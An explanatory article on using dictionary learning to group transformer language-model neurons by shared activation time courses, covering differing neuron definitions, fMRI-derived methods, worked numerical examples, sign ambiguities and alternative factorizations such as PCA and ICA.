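# Grouping transformer neurons by shared response patterns with dictionary learning

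## Transformer neurons and their responses over a text

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns a text into long lists of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer until it can predict a word. Each position in these lists is usually called a neuron, and researchers can record its value at every word of the text. Dictionary learning is one way to group neurons. It takes the curve of each neuron's activity over the text, finds a small set of curves that many neurons share, and describes every neuron as a mixture of a few of them. Researchers don't yet know whether the resulting groups correspond to anything in the model.

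Researchers group neurons because there are so many of them. In *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted 131,072 neurons in Llama 3-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters. One person spending a minute on each neuron's response curve would need more than a year of full-time work to view them all. Sun and colleagues add that the main trends would probably still be hard to see, because the curves are noisy and many look alike.

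Automation solves part of this problem. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2, though its explanations were worse than human ones. But someone would still have to read all of these explanations, and explaining each neuron separately doesn't show which neurons are active together.

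### From tokens to the feed-forward block

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts with one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The vector has 768 numbers in BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and 4,096 in Llama 3-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT and 32 in Llama 3-8B.

Each layer has two parts, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

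The feed-forward block computes

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

where x is the token's vector. The matrix W_in widens the vector, from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 in Llama 3-8B according to Meta's own description of the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The function g, a nonlinearity, then acts on each of the 14,336 numbers separately. Finally W_out brings the result back down to 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues offer a helpful way to picture this. Each of the numbers in the middle works as a detector for some pattern in x, and the stronger the match, the more of one particular row of W_out goes into the output. (Llama models have an extra step in the middle, a gate. A second matrix also widens x, and the block passes one of the two widened vectors through the nonlinearity before multiplying them together, number by number.)

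### Three units that go by the name of neuron

Studies of neuron groups don't all count the same thing, and the differences are easy to miss because the totals sometimes agree.

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the hidden units, the values in the middle of the feed-forward block after the nonlinearity. Alammar (2021) uses the word the same way in *Ecco*, a software library for looking inside language models, and records 3,072 neurons in each layer of BERT. Under this definition, Llama 3-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total.

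Sun and colleagues instead count the output dimensions of the feed-forward block, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 neurons in each Llama model they studied and 12 × 768 = 9,216 in BERT. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, use the same unit in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Two later papers from that group use different recording points. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, record the two widened vectors that are multiplied together at the gate. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, record the output of the whole layer, including attention and the residual stream.

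It is not entirely clear whether Sun and colleagues record the output of the feed-forward block or of the whole layer. They place their neurons in the block's second matrix, but they also speak of reading the responses from "the layer's output". The difference could matter because the output of a whole layer is a running sum. Position 17 holds largely the same total after layer 10 as after layer 11, so its two curves would look alike for that reason alone.

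The remaining definition of a neuron comes from the attention block. For each token, an attention head (one of several parallel copies of the mechanism in a layer) computes a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. In BERT these vectors have 64 positions, so the dot product is a sum of 64 products. *Coupling Artificial Neurons in BERT and Biological Neurons in the Human Brain* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) treats each position as a neuron. Its activation over a short stretch of text is the mean of the products of every token's query entry with every token's key entry at that position. This equals the average query entry times the average key entry.

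BERT again has 9,216 neurons, from 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 positions per head. These are different neurons from those of Sun and colleagues, and the totals match only because 12 heads of 64 positions make up the model's 768 dimensions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through FMRI-Based Neural Encoding*, adopted the query-key definition for models that handle pictures as well as text.

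| Unit | Study | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit after the nonlinearity | Alammar | 3,072 per layer of BERT |
| Output dimension of the feed-forward block | Sun and colleagues | 9,216 in BERT; 131,072 in each of Llama 1, 2 and 3 |
| Query-key dimension | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 9,216 in BERT |
| Query-key dimension | Ren and colleagues | 9,216 (vision) and 6,144 (text) in CLIP; 4,608 per branch in METER; 9,216 each in ViT and RoBERTa |

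There is a good theoretical reason to think the choice of unit matters for more than the count. In a network that consists of two matrices in a row, x W₁ W₂, we can rotate the vector after the first matrix and undo the rotation before the second. The output stays the same although every number in the middle changes, so no single number there can have a fixed meaning. If a nonlinearity acts on each number separately between the matrices, undoing the rotation no longer restores the output, and the individual positions become special. Researchers call such a set of positions a privileged basis. The hidden units of the feed-forward block form a privileged basis, but its output dimensions don't, because no such function acts on them before they join the residual stream.

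Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared hidden units with output dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is", and ranked the units by their estimated influence on that choice. Then they kept only the top-ranked units, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Sets of hidden units could be about 100 times smaller than sets of output dimensions and still preserve the preference. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 hidden units were enough to preserve nearly all of it.

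This result makes me-too counts hard to compare across studies, and it suggests caution about reading much into any single member of a group in Sun and colleagues' study. It doesn't show that groups of output dimensions with similar curves are meaningless, because it comes from a test of grammar with units ranked by influence.

### Time courses and the matrix X

The recording has the same form for any choice of unit. As the model reads a text, the researcher records the value of every neuron at each step. The sequence of values for one neuron is its time course. Together, the time courses form a matrix X with one row for each of the t steps and one column for each of the n neurons.

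Here is an invented example with six tokens and four neurons:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| chased | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| red | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| ball | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 never have the same value, yet they are similar in the sense that matters here. Both are low at "The", high at "dog", in between at "chased", and so on. The usual measure of this is the Pearson correlation. For two columns x and y with means x̄ and ȳ it is

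r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Subtracting the means removes differences in level, and the division removes differences in scale, so the correlation compares only the shapes of the neurons' responses. Neuron 1 has a correlation of 1 with neuron 2, −1 with neuron 3, whose responses have the opposite shape, and 0 with neuron 4.

In the *FNF* paper, Liu and colleagues compare time courses with Spearman correlation instead of Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation uses only the rank of each value, from lowest to highest. They worry that Pearson correlation can be high for two curves that have similar values but different courses, for instance when one climbs steadily and the other peaks early. Using ranks also limits the effect of a single token with an extreme value, but it ignores how large a peak is.

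This similarity describes only when neurons respond on one particular text. Two neurons can have matching columns even if they are 25 layers apart with no direct link between them, and their responses might not match on the next text. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 131,072 neurons make about 8.6 billion pairs. Dictionary learning avoids these comparisons by searching for the shared curves directly.

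### Voxels, blood and functional networks

The method and much of the vocabulary in this field come from research on the human brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner takes a three-dimensional image of the whole brain every second or two. Each image, called a volume, is made up of small boxes called voxels, a few millimetres on each side. A voxel's value reflects the level of oxygen in the blood there, which changes when nearby nerve cells are active. So each voxel has a time course too, with one value per volume.

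To compare neurons with voxels, Sun and colleagues needed both kinds of time course sampled at the same intervals. They used recordings of 59 people listening to a spoken story called "Shapes", from a public collection named Narratives. Liu and colleagues, who had used the same story in their 2023 study of BERT, report that it lasts 6 minutes 45 seconds and has 910 words, and that each recording has 270 volumes, one every 1.5 seconds. BERT splits the story into 1,095 tokens, or about four per volume. Sun and colleagues averaged each neuron's values over the tokens within each volume, so their X for a Llama model should have about 270 rows and 131,072 columns. Ren and colleagues used film clips with one volume per second, and took the first frame of each second as the picture for that step.

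There is a second mismatch. Blood responds slowly, so the signal in a voxel rises and falls some seconds after the nerve cells were active. Researchers describe the delay with a standard curve, the canonical hemodynamic response function, which gives the typical blood response to one brief burst of activity. Sun and colleagues take the version in SPM, a widely used software package for brain imaging, and apply it to each neuron's time course by convolution:

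x̃(t) = Σₛ h(s) · x(t − s)

Here x is the averaged time course, h is the standard curve, and s runs over the volumes since the activity. Each value in x is treated as setting off a small blood response, and x̃ is the sum of these responses. The result lines up better with the brain data but is much smoother than what the model computed. A spike at one word becomes a low rise spread over several volumes, and neurons that respond to neighbouring words end up with similar curves. Researchers who aren't comparing the model with brain data can skip this step. Alammar and *FNF* both keep one time step per token.

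The last borrowed term, functional network, comes from brain research, where it means a set of brain regions whose activity regularly rises and falls together, during a task or at rest. The default mode network, for example, takes part in many kinds of mental activity. The regions in a network don't have to be neighbours, and one region can belong to several networks. Neuroscientists commonly treat the signal in a voxel as a weighted sum of the signals of the networks it belongs to. By analogy, a functional network in a language model is a set of neurons that are regularly active together.

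Lv, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse representation of whole-brain fMRI signals for identification of functional networks*, used dictionary learning to find brain networks, treating each voxel's signal as a weighted sum of a few network signals. Others had already applied sparse methods to fMRI, but Lv and colleagues analysed the whole brain at once. They scanned people during a memory task and put each person's data in a matrix with a row for each volume and a column for each of more than 40,000 voxels. From each matrix they learned 400 time courses shared across voxels, along with weights for how much each time course contributed to each voxel. They then mapped each time course's weights onto the brain. One map came from a time course that followed the task, another came from one that ran opposite to it, and a third matched the default mode network. The maps overlapped in places,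 as expected if regions belong to several networks.

*A Dictionary Learning Approach for Signal Sampling in Task-Based fMRI* gives two reasons for choosing dictionary learning over the other methods brain researchers already had for splitting up a matrix. Dictionary learning doesn't force the shared curves to be orthogonal (roughly, uncorrelated), and it assumes that each voxel uses only a few of them. That assumption fits the evidence that a brain region takes part in only a few networks at any moment, one or two dozen at most.

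Sun and colleagues kept this setup but replaced the voxels with neurons. Xintao Hu, Junwei Han and Tianming Liu co-wrote both papers, which helps explain the continuity. One obstacle to applying the method to transformers is the number of neurons. In their pruning paper, Liu and colleagues note that independent component analysis, an older relative of dictionary learning, usually handles no more than 100,000 voxels in brain studies. By their count, a model with six or seven billion parameters can have millions of neurons, so they ran the analysis one layer at a time.

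A less obvious obstacle is that some of the support for the method comes from brain research and doesn't carry over to transformers. Lv and colleagues could compare their maps with known anatomy and earlier scans, and a map that matched the default mode network was a sign that the method had found something real. A neuron in Llama 3-8B has a layer number and an index, but no atlas shows which neurons belong together. The method also assumes from the start that each unit takes part in only a few networks. That assumption is based on evidence about the cortex, and for transformer neurons it is a guess, though perhaps a good one.

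## How dictionary learning finds response patterns that many neurons share

Dictionary learning approximates X, the matrix of time courses, as a product of two other matrices:

X ≈ DA

Each of the k columns of the dictionary D is an atom, a time course that many neurons can share. A holds k coefficients for each neuron, which give the weight of each atom in that neuron's time course. The researcher chooses k, the dictionary size, in advance. Sun and colleagues set it to 64 for all four of their models. Their matrix for Llama 3-8B has about 35 million entries. Dictionary learning reduces these to 64 curves of about 270 values each, plus a column of coefficients per neuron that should be mostly zeros.

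Getting from a text to groups of neurons takes up to six steps:

1. Record the value of every neuron at every token.
2. Average each neuron's values over the tokens in each fMRI volume.
3. Convolve the result with the blood-response curve.
4. Normalize each time course.
5. Factorize X into D and A.
6. Assign each neuron to an atom.

Steps 2 and 3 are necessary only for comparing the model with brain data. For step 2, Sun and colleagues used a transcript with word timings to match tokens to volumes, and they dropped the volumes from before the story began and after it ended. Researchers without brain data can easily put several texts into one matrix. In the *FNF* paper, Liu and colleagues joined ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, end to end so that one factorization covered them all.

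Step 4 gives the time courses a common scale. The factorization minimizes squared error, so a neuron whose responses are ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, and without normalization the atoms would mostly follow a few such neurons. Brain researchers usually give every time course a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Lv and colleagues did this for voxels, and *Group-wise sparse coding for the discovery of functional connectivity-based biomarkers*, which compares young people with and without autism, does it too. In their pruning paper, Liu and colleagues apply the same step to each neuron in a language model to help the analysis pick up which neurons are active at the same time.

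### What the factorization minimizes

The standard objective is

minimize ‖X − DA‖² + λ Σ|a|, with every atom of length at most 1

The first term is the squared error, summed over every entry of X. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the coefficients and multiplies the total by λ, which the researcher sets. A larger λ gives a worse fit with fewer atoms per neuron.

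The penalty uses absolute values because they can make coefficients exactly zero. A penalty on squared coefficients would only keep them small, as Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) point out in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*. The slope of a² vanishes near zero, so a tiny coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty. The steepness of |a| is the same everywhere away from zero, so each unit of coefficient adds λ to the penalty however small the coefficient already is, and an atom that would reduce the error by less than λ per unit is left out. No formula predicts how many atoms a given λ will leave in, so researchers usually choose it by trial. Lv and colleagues say there is no accepted criterion for choosing it, and they found that their brain networks were coarse and noisy when λ was too small and almost disappeared when it was too large.

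Each atom's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is limited to at most 1 so that rescaling can't get around the penalty. Without this limit, we could multiply every atom by 1,000 and divide every coefficient by 1,000. The product DA would stay the same, and so would the fit, but the penalty would be a thousandth of what it was. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero, and λ would have no effect. With the limit, a small coefficient means a small contribution.

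The exact form of this objective varies between papers. Mairal and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, as does the standard implementation in the Python library scikit-learn. The ½ doubles the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so λ = 3 in the formula above corresponds to λ = 1.5 in theirs. Ren and colleagues omit the ½ and the limit on atom length. Sun and colleagues omit the limit and also the square, and their formula minimizes only over the coefficients, as if the atoms were already known. Both groups cite Mairal and colleagues for the method, so they probably solved the standard problem and wrote it imprecisely, but someone who tried to reproduce their results from the printed formulas would get something different.

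### Three neurons by hand

Take a text with four steps and a dictionary with two atoms. Atom 1 is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, which is active in the first half of the text, and atom 2 is (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which is active in the second half. Dividing by √2 gives them a length of 1. Let λ = 3. The three neurons have the time courses

- neuron 1: (3, 3, 0, 0)
- neuron 2: (2, 2, 1, 1)
- neuron 3: (−3, −3, 0, 0)

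To find the coefficients, we first take the dot product of each neuron with each atom. For neuron 1 and atom 1 it is (3 + 3)/√2 = 4.24. If there were no penalty, this would be the coefficient, and the fit would be perfect. With the penalty, the cost of giving atom 1 a positive coefficient a is

(a − 4.24)² + 3a

which is lowest at a = 4.24 − 1.5 = 2.74. The penalty has pulled the coefficient towards zero by λ/2. The cost there is 10.5, compared with 12.7 for the perfect fit and 18 for leaving the atom out.

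Neuron 2 has dot products of 2.83 with atom 1 and 1.41 with atom 2. Subtracting 1.5 from the first gives a coefficient of 1.33. The second is smaller than 1.5, so its coefficient is zero. Neuron 3 has a dot product of −4.24 with atom 1, and moving it 1.5 towards zero gives a coefficient of −2.74.

| Neuron | Time course | Coefficients | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3, 0, 0) | (2.74, 0) | (1.94, 1.94, 0, 0) |
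| 2 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1.33, 0) | (0.94, 0.94, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (−3, −3, 0, 0) | (−2.74, 0) | (−1.94, −1.94, 0, 0) |

The reconstructions are all too small, which is a normal side effect of the penalty. Neuron 2's reconstruction is also missing its activity in the second half of the text. Neuron 2 was a mixture of both atoms, but including the weaker one would have increased the penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

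(This example skips normalization to keep the numbers readable. If we subtracted each neuron's mean first, all three would have the same shape up to size and sign, and one atom would be enough.)

The calculation also shows why the scale of the time courses matters. An atom gets a nonzero coefficient only if its dot product with the neuron is larger than λ/2, and the dot product depends on how large the neuron's responses are. Neurons 1 and 2 from the earlier table for "The dog chased the red ball" have a correlation of 1, but neuron 2's rises and falls are only a fifth as large. After we subtract the means, their dot products with an atom of exactly their shape are 2 and 0.4. At λ = 1, neuron 1 gets a coefficient of 1.5 and neuron 2 gets zero, so only neuron 1 joins the group even though their response patterns have the same shape.

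The effect of λ depends on how the time courses are normalized. If each has a mean of zero and a length of 1, its dot product with an atom of length 1 is their Pearson correlation. Sun and colleagues used λ = 0.15, so in the version with the ½, the first atom used for a neuron would need a correlation of at least 0.15 with it, which is a low but real threshold. If each time course is instead scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its length with 270 volumes is √270, or about 16.4, and the same λ requires a correlation of only about 0.009, which hardly enforces sparsity. Sun and colleagues report that they scaled the voxels to length 1 but don't report a scale for the neurons, so it is hard to know how sparse their coefficients were. Ren and colleagues also used 0.15, but for different models, different units and 128 atoms, so the two studies weren't necessarily equally strict.

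### Learning the atoms

In the example we already had the atoms. In practice we have to learn them together with the coefficients, which is harder because each depends on the other. If we hold the atoms fixed, finding the coefficients is a convex problem, meaning that a solution we can't improve by small changes is the best there is. Finding the atoms is also convex if we hold the coefficients fixed, but the problem isn't convex when both can change. Most algorithms therefore alternate between updating the coefficients and updating the atoms.

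Older algorithms went through the entire dataset before each change to the atoms. Mairal and colleagues developed an online algorithm, which updates the atoms after processing a single column of X or a small batch of columns. They had image processing in mind, where a typical dataset might be 100,000 patches of 10 by 10 pixels. The matrix for a language model has a similar shape, with many fairly short columns, so neurons can take the place of patches.

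Each round has three parts, starting with sparse coding. The algorithm draws a neuron's time course x at random and computes its coefficients a using the current atoms. In the example, we could compute each coefficient separately only because the two atoms don't overlap. Learned atoms are usually correlated, so changing one atom's coefficient changes the best value for another's. Mairal and colleagues use LARS, which starts with λ large enough to make every coefficient zero and follows the exact solution as λ decreases. They found that simpler methods, which adjust one coefficient at a time, become slow when atoms are highly correlated.

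The second part updates two running sums, P and Q:

P ← P + aaᵀ

Q ← Q + xaᵀ

P is a k × k matrix that records how strongly neurons use each atom and which atoms they use together. Q has one column per atom, which is the sum of all the time courses so far, each multiplied by its coefficient for that atom. P and Q contain everything the algorithm needs from the neurons it has already processed. In the study by Sun and colleagues, P would have 64 × 64 entries and Q about 270 × 64, and neither would grow with the number of neurons.

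The third part updates the atoms, one at a time. For atom j it computes

u = dⱼ + (qⱼ − D pⱼ) / Pⱼⱼ

where dⱼ is the current atom and qⱼ and pⱼ are the j-th columns of Q and P. If u is longer than 1, the algorithm scales it down to length 1, and the result is the new atom. The term in brackets collects what is left of the time courses after the current atoms have done their part, weighted by how much each neuron uses atom j. So an atom moves towards whatever its own neurons have in common that the dictionary doesn't yet capture.

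We can try this on the three neurons. For atom 1, P₁₁ is 2.74² + 1.33² + 2.74² = 16.8. The first column of Q is

2.74 × (3, 3, 0, 0) + 1.33 × (2, 2, 1, 1) − 2.74 × (−3, −3, 0, 0) = (19.1, 19.1, 1.3, 1.3)

No neuron uses both atoms, so the formula reduces to dividing this column by 16.8, which gives (1.14, 1.14, 0.08, 0.08). Dividing that by its length, 1.61, gives the new atom, (0.705, 0.705, 0.049, 0.049). It has tilted very slightly from the old atom, (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0), towards neuron 2, the only neuron with activity in the second half. Neuron 3 shifts the atom in the same direction as neuron 1 because its negative responses are multiplied by a negative coefficient.

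No neuron uses atom 2, so P₂₂ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Mairal and colleagues say that unused atoms occasionally turn up in every dictionary learning method, and that the common fix is to replace them with randomly chosen columns of the data. Here, atom 2 would be replaced with one of the three neurons' columns, scaled to length 1, before the next round.

The running sums include outdated coefficients from early rounds, when the atoms were still poor. Mairal and colleagues prove that under some reasonable assumptions this stops mattering in the long run, and they describe a version that gives old rounds less weight. They can't prove that the final dictionary is the best one, for their algorithm or any other. The algorithm settles on a dictionary that small changes no longer improve. A different starting point can lead to different atoms, so it is worth checking whether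 the same atoms appear in repeated runs.

Once the atoms are final, one more pass computes the coefficients of all neurons with D fixed. The online version in scikit-learn learns the atoms with the penalty on absolute values, but by default it computes the final coefficients with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds atoms one by one up to a maximum number. The default therefore uses one definition of sparsity to learn the dictionary and another to group the neurons.

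### Arbitrary signs and misplaced neurons

Multiply atom 1 in the example by −1, so that it becomes (−1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and multiply its coefficients by −1 as well, so that they become −2.74, −1.33 and 2.74. Every reconstruction stays the same. The penalty doesn't change either, because it ignores signs, and the atom still has a length of 1. So the data can't tell us which version is right, and the sign that comes out of the algorithm depends on how it started. With 64 atoms, there are 2⁶⁴ dictionaries that differ only in their signs and fit equally well. (The order of the atoms is arbitrary too. "Atom 9" is a label from one run.)

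This affects how we should read the brain maps in these studies. Sun and colleagues fit each voxel's time course with the same atoms. For atom 9 of Llama 3-8B, they report activation of the language network and two salience networks, and deactivation of the lateral visual cortex. If we flip the atom's sign, its weights in the brain flip too, so the activated regions become deactivated and vice versa. The map therefore shows that the language and visual regions go in opposite directions, but which of them counts as active is a convention unless we also look at the signs of the neurons' coefficients.

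The sign matters even more in step 6, which assigns neurons to atoms. Sun and colleagues assign each neuron to the atom for which its coefficient is largest. Taken literally, this rule assigns neuron 3 to the wrong atom. Its coefficients are −2.74 for atom 1 and 0 for atom 2, so it goes to atom 2, even though it responds only in the first half of the text and atom 2 is active only in the second. Using the coefficient with the largest absolute value correctly assigns neuron 3 to atom 1.

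If we flip the sign of atom 1 before assigning groups, neuron 3 has the positive coefficient and goes to atom 1, while neurons 1 and 2 have coefficients of −2.74 and −1.33 there and both go to atom 2. The fit is identical, but every neuron has changed groups. The outcome depends on a sign that the algorithm picked arbitrarily, so a rule like this can't be describing the model.

Assigning each neuron to the atom with its largest signed coefficient misplaces neurons whose strongest coefficient is negative. If signs are roughly balanced, this could affect about half the neurons. Such a neuron would go to the atom with its largest positive coefficient or, if it has none, to one of the many atoms with a coefficient of zero. Most software would pick the first of these atoms, so one group would collect many of the neurons that have no positive coefficient.

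Sun and colleagues may have required coefficients to be non-negative, though they don't mention this and their formula doesn't include it. Lv and colleagues did so in the brain study that the method comes from, so that networks that are active during a task and networks that go quiet during it would end up in separate atoms, rather than in one atom with coefficients of both signs. Under that constraint, the largest coefficient is also the largest by absolute size, so the rule is harmless. The constraint would also change what the 64 atoms mean. A curve and its mirror image would need two atoms, so in the extreme case 64 atoms would describe only 32 different patterns.

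A third option is to keep both signs but treat them as separate groups. scikit-learn has a setting that splits each neuron's coefficients into a positive and a negative part. Neurons 1 and 2 would then be in the group that follows atom 1, and neuron 3 would be in the group that follows atom 1 with its sign flipped.

Whether neurons 1 and 3 belong in the same group depends on the architecture. For the output dimensions that Sun and colleagues count, the architecture is a reason to group by absolute size and ignore sign. As with the rotation described earlier, we could reverse the sign of one output dimension everywhere a Llama model writes to it and reads from it, and every prediction would stay the same. Whether such a neuron goes up or down with an atom is therefore an accident of training. In BERT's hidden units, however, the nonlinearity removes nearly all negative values, so a neuron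 that is active in the first half of a text and one that is active everywhere else have detected different things.

However we handle signs, assigning each neuron to one atom discards the information that its response mixes several patterns. Neuron 2 was part of both patterns before the penalty removed the weaker one. Had its time course been (3, 3, 2.9, 2.9), it would have kept two nearly equal coefficients, 2.74 and 2.60, and the rule would still have put it in the first group only. Lv and colleagues avoided this by counting a voxel as part of every network for which it had a coefficient above zero. Liu and colleagues instead set a cutoff, so a neuron can be in several groups or in none. For pruning, they split 3,200 text samples into batches of 40, extract 128 networks from each batch, and keep a neuron if it passes the cutoff in any network from any batch. This suits pruning because losing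 an important neuron is worse than keeping a useless one. It would be less suitable for sorting neurons into groups, since more neurons pass as more batches are run.

### Other ways to factorize the same matrix

Dictionary learning is one of several methods that write X as a product DA. The methods place different constraints on D and A, which is enough to produce different groups from the same neurons. The table shows the results for the three neurons with k = 2. In every row except the second, neurons are assigned to groups by absolute size.

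| Method | Requirement | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning | Few nonzero coefficients, of either sign | 1, 2 and 3 together |
| The same, assigned by largest signed coefficient | As above | 1 and 2 together; 3 with an unrelated atom |
| Dictionary learning with positive coefficients | Few nonzero coefficients, none negative | 1 and 2 together; 3 alone |
| k-means | One coefficient per neuron, equal to 1 | 1 and 2 together; 3 alone |
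| Principal component analysis | Orthogonal atoms | 1, 2 and 3 together |
| Independent component analysis | Coefficients statistically independent across neurons | Undetermined with three neurons |
| Non-negative factorization | No negative numbers in D or A | 1 and 2 together or apart; 3 in no group |

The most familiar of these is probably k-means, the standard clustering method. In terms of DA, it gives each neuron exactly one atom with a coefficient of 1, and each atom is the average of the neurons in its cluster. Neurons 1 and 2 have similar values, so they form a cluster with the average (2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5). Neuron 3 is far from both and forms its own cluster. The signs are unambiguous because every coefficient is 1, and no separate assignment rule is needed because the factorization already assigns each neuron to one atom. However, no neuron can be a mixture of atoms, and a neuron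 and its mirror image count as being as different as two neurons can be.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the atom that accounts for as much of X as possible, then repeats this on the remainder, keeping each new atom orthogonal to the earlier ones. Without subtracting means, the first atom for the three neurons is (0.70, 0.70, 0.07, 0.07) and the second is (−0.07, −0.07, 0.70, 0.70). The neurons' coefficients on these atoms are (4.22, −0.40), (2.95, 1.14) and (−4.22, 0.40). All three neurons belong to the first atom if each is assigned by its largest absolute coefficient, but neuron 3 moves to the second atom if the largest signed coefficient is used, so PCA has the same problem with signs as dictionary learning.

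None of these coefficients is zero, which is typical of PCA. It reconstructs X with the smallest possible error for a given k, but nearly every neuron uses every atom, and the first atom tends to collect a large share of the neurons. In their pruning paper, Liu and colleagues object that PCA chooses its directions by variance alone, not by what the neurons do. That seems fair, though dictionary learning doesn't account for what neurons do either, since its penalty only makes the memberships cleaner.

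Independent component analysis (ICA) is the main alternative in this literature, and all three papers by Liu and colleagues from 2025 and 2026 use it. Liu and colleagues describe the steps in their study of key neurons. The first is whitening, which subtracts the means and then transforms the data so that the components are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. This is essentially PCA with rescaling. Whitened components stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so whitening alone doesn't determine which rotation to use. ICA uses the rotation that makes each component's values as far from a normal distribution as possible. A mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves, so the components furthest from normal distributions are the best candidates for the original signals.

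The FastICA algorithm finds one component at a time by repeating

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

where z is the whitened data, E is the average over the data, w is the direction of the component, and g is a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent. After each repetition it scales w back to length 1, and if there are several components it also keeps their directions orthogonal. It stops when w no longer changes.

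Temporal ICA looks for time courses that are independent of each other. Spatial ICA, which Liu and colleagues use in the pruning and *FNF* papers, looks for independent maps, meaning that a neuron's weight in one network should give no information about its weight in another. Spatial ICA has no sparsity penalty, but it often produces roughly sparse maps because it favors weight distributions that are far from a bell curve, such as one with most weights near zero and a few large ones.

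ICA can't choose a rotation in the worked example, because three neurons whitened down to two components always form an equilateral triangle, whatever their responses were. With thousands of neurons whose weights on the two patterns varied independently, ICA should recover roughly the original two atoms. Neurons 1 and 3 would then have weights of equal size and opposite sign on the first atom, and neuron 2 would have a larger weight on the first than on the second. The signs and scales of the components are arbitrary here too. Signs can matter later, because the *FNF* paper defines a network's activity as the plain average of its neurons' time courses. If a network contained both neuron 1 and neuron 3, they would cancel each other out, and the average of our three neurons would be (0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which resembles none of them.

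Non-negative matrix factorization removes the ambiguity about signs by allowing no negative numbers in D or A, so atoms can add up but never cancel. Mairal and colleagues cite work by Lee and Seung in which this gave more localized features for images of faces than a PCA-like method. Unlike pixel values, though, neurons' time courses are often negative. Neuron 3 can't be a sum of non-negative atoms, so its best fit has coefficients of zero. Normalization makes this worse, since subtracting the mean makes a good part of every time course negative. For the same reason, scikit-learn's demonstration *Faces dataset decompositions* fits PCA to images with the mean removed but fits the non-negative method to the original images.

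Even for neurons 1 and 2, two different groupings fit the data with zero error. With the two atoms from the example, both neurons belong mainly to atom 1, while with a dictionary made of the two neurons themselves, scaled to length 1, each neuron is its own group. A sparsity penalty would make one solution score better than the other, and Mairal and colleagues show that their algorithm can handle this combination with only a small change. The algorithm can also penalize the atoms, which gives a form of sparse PCA. Each atom would then be active at only a few steps, which might suit neurons that respond to particular words better than neurons that follow a whole scene of a story.

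## The view that the patterns mark brain-like groups of neurons

Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the University of Georgia think an atom marks a group of neurons that work together, much as the regions of a functional brain network do. They also think we can find out which brain networks a group resembles by looking for the atom's time course in the brains of people who heard the same story.

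Earlier work found that when a person listens to a story and a language model reads the transcript, a regression called an encoding model can predict part of the person's brain activity from the model's activations. Sun and colleagues see this as a hint that models and brains process language in similar ways. But most encoding models use all the activations of a layer together, and a good prediction from 4,096 numbers doesn't show which of them contributed or whether they fall into groups. The brain has specialized networks, so Sun and colleagues think a model plausibly has similar ones, which studies of whole layers would have missed.

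### Single neurons in BERT matched to brain networks

In 2023, Liu and colleagues looked for this organization in BERT by comparing each of its 9,216 query-key neurons directly with 128 brain networks, without using dictionary learning.

To find the networks, Liu and colleagues trained a deep belief network, here a stack of three small neural networks with 512, 256 and 128 units, on the brain volumes. Each of the 128 units at the top gives one brain network, with a map of its voxels and a time course. The recordings came from two stories in the Narratives collection, "Shapes", with 59 listeners, and "Pie Man", for which they used 75. The maps are the same for both stories, but each listener has their own time courses, which they averaged.

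They then matched each neuron to the brain network whose time course had the highest Pearson correlation with its own. The match was statistically significant for 9,176 neurons in "Pie Man" (99.57%) and 9,097 in "Shapes" (98.71%), and the average correlation rose fairly steadily from the first layer to the last. They also picked the best-matching neuron for each network. These correlations averaged 0.44 in both stories, all 128 were significant, and these neurons were most often in layers 10 to 12.

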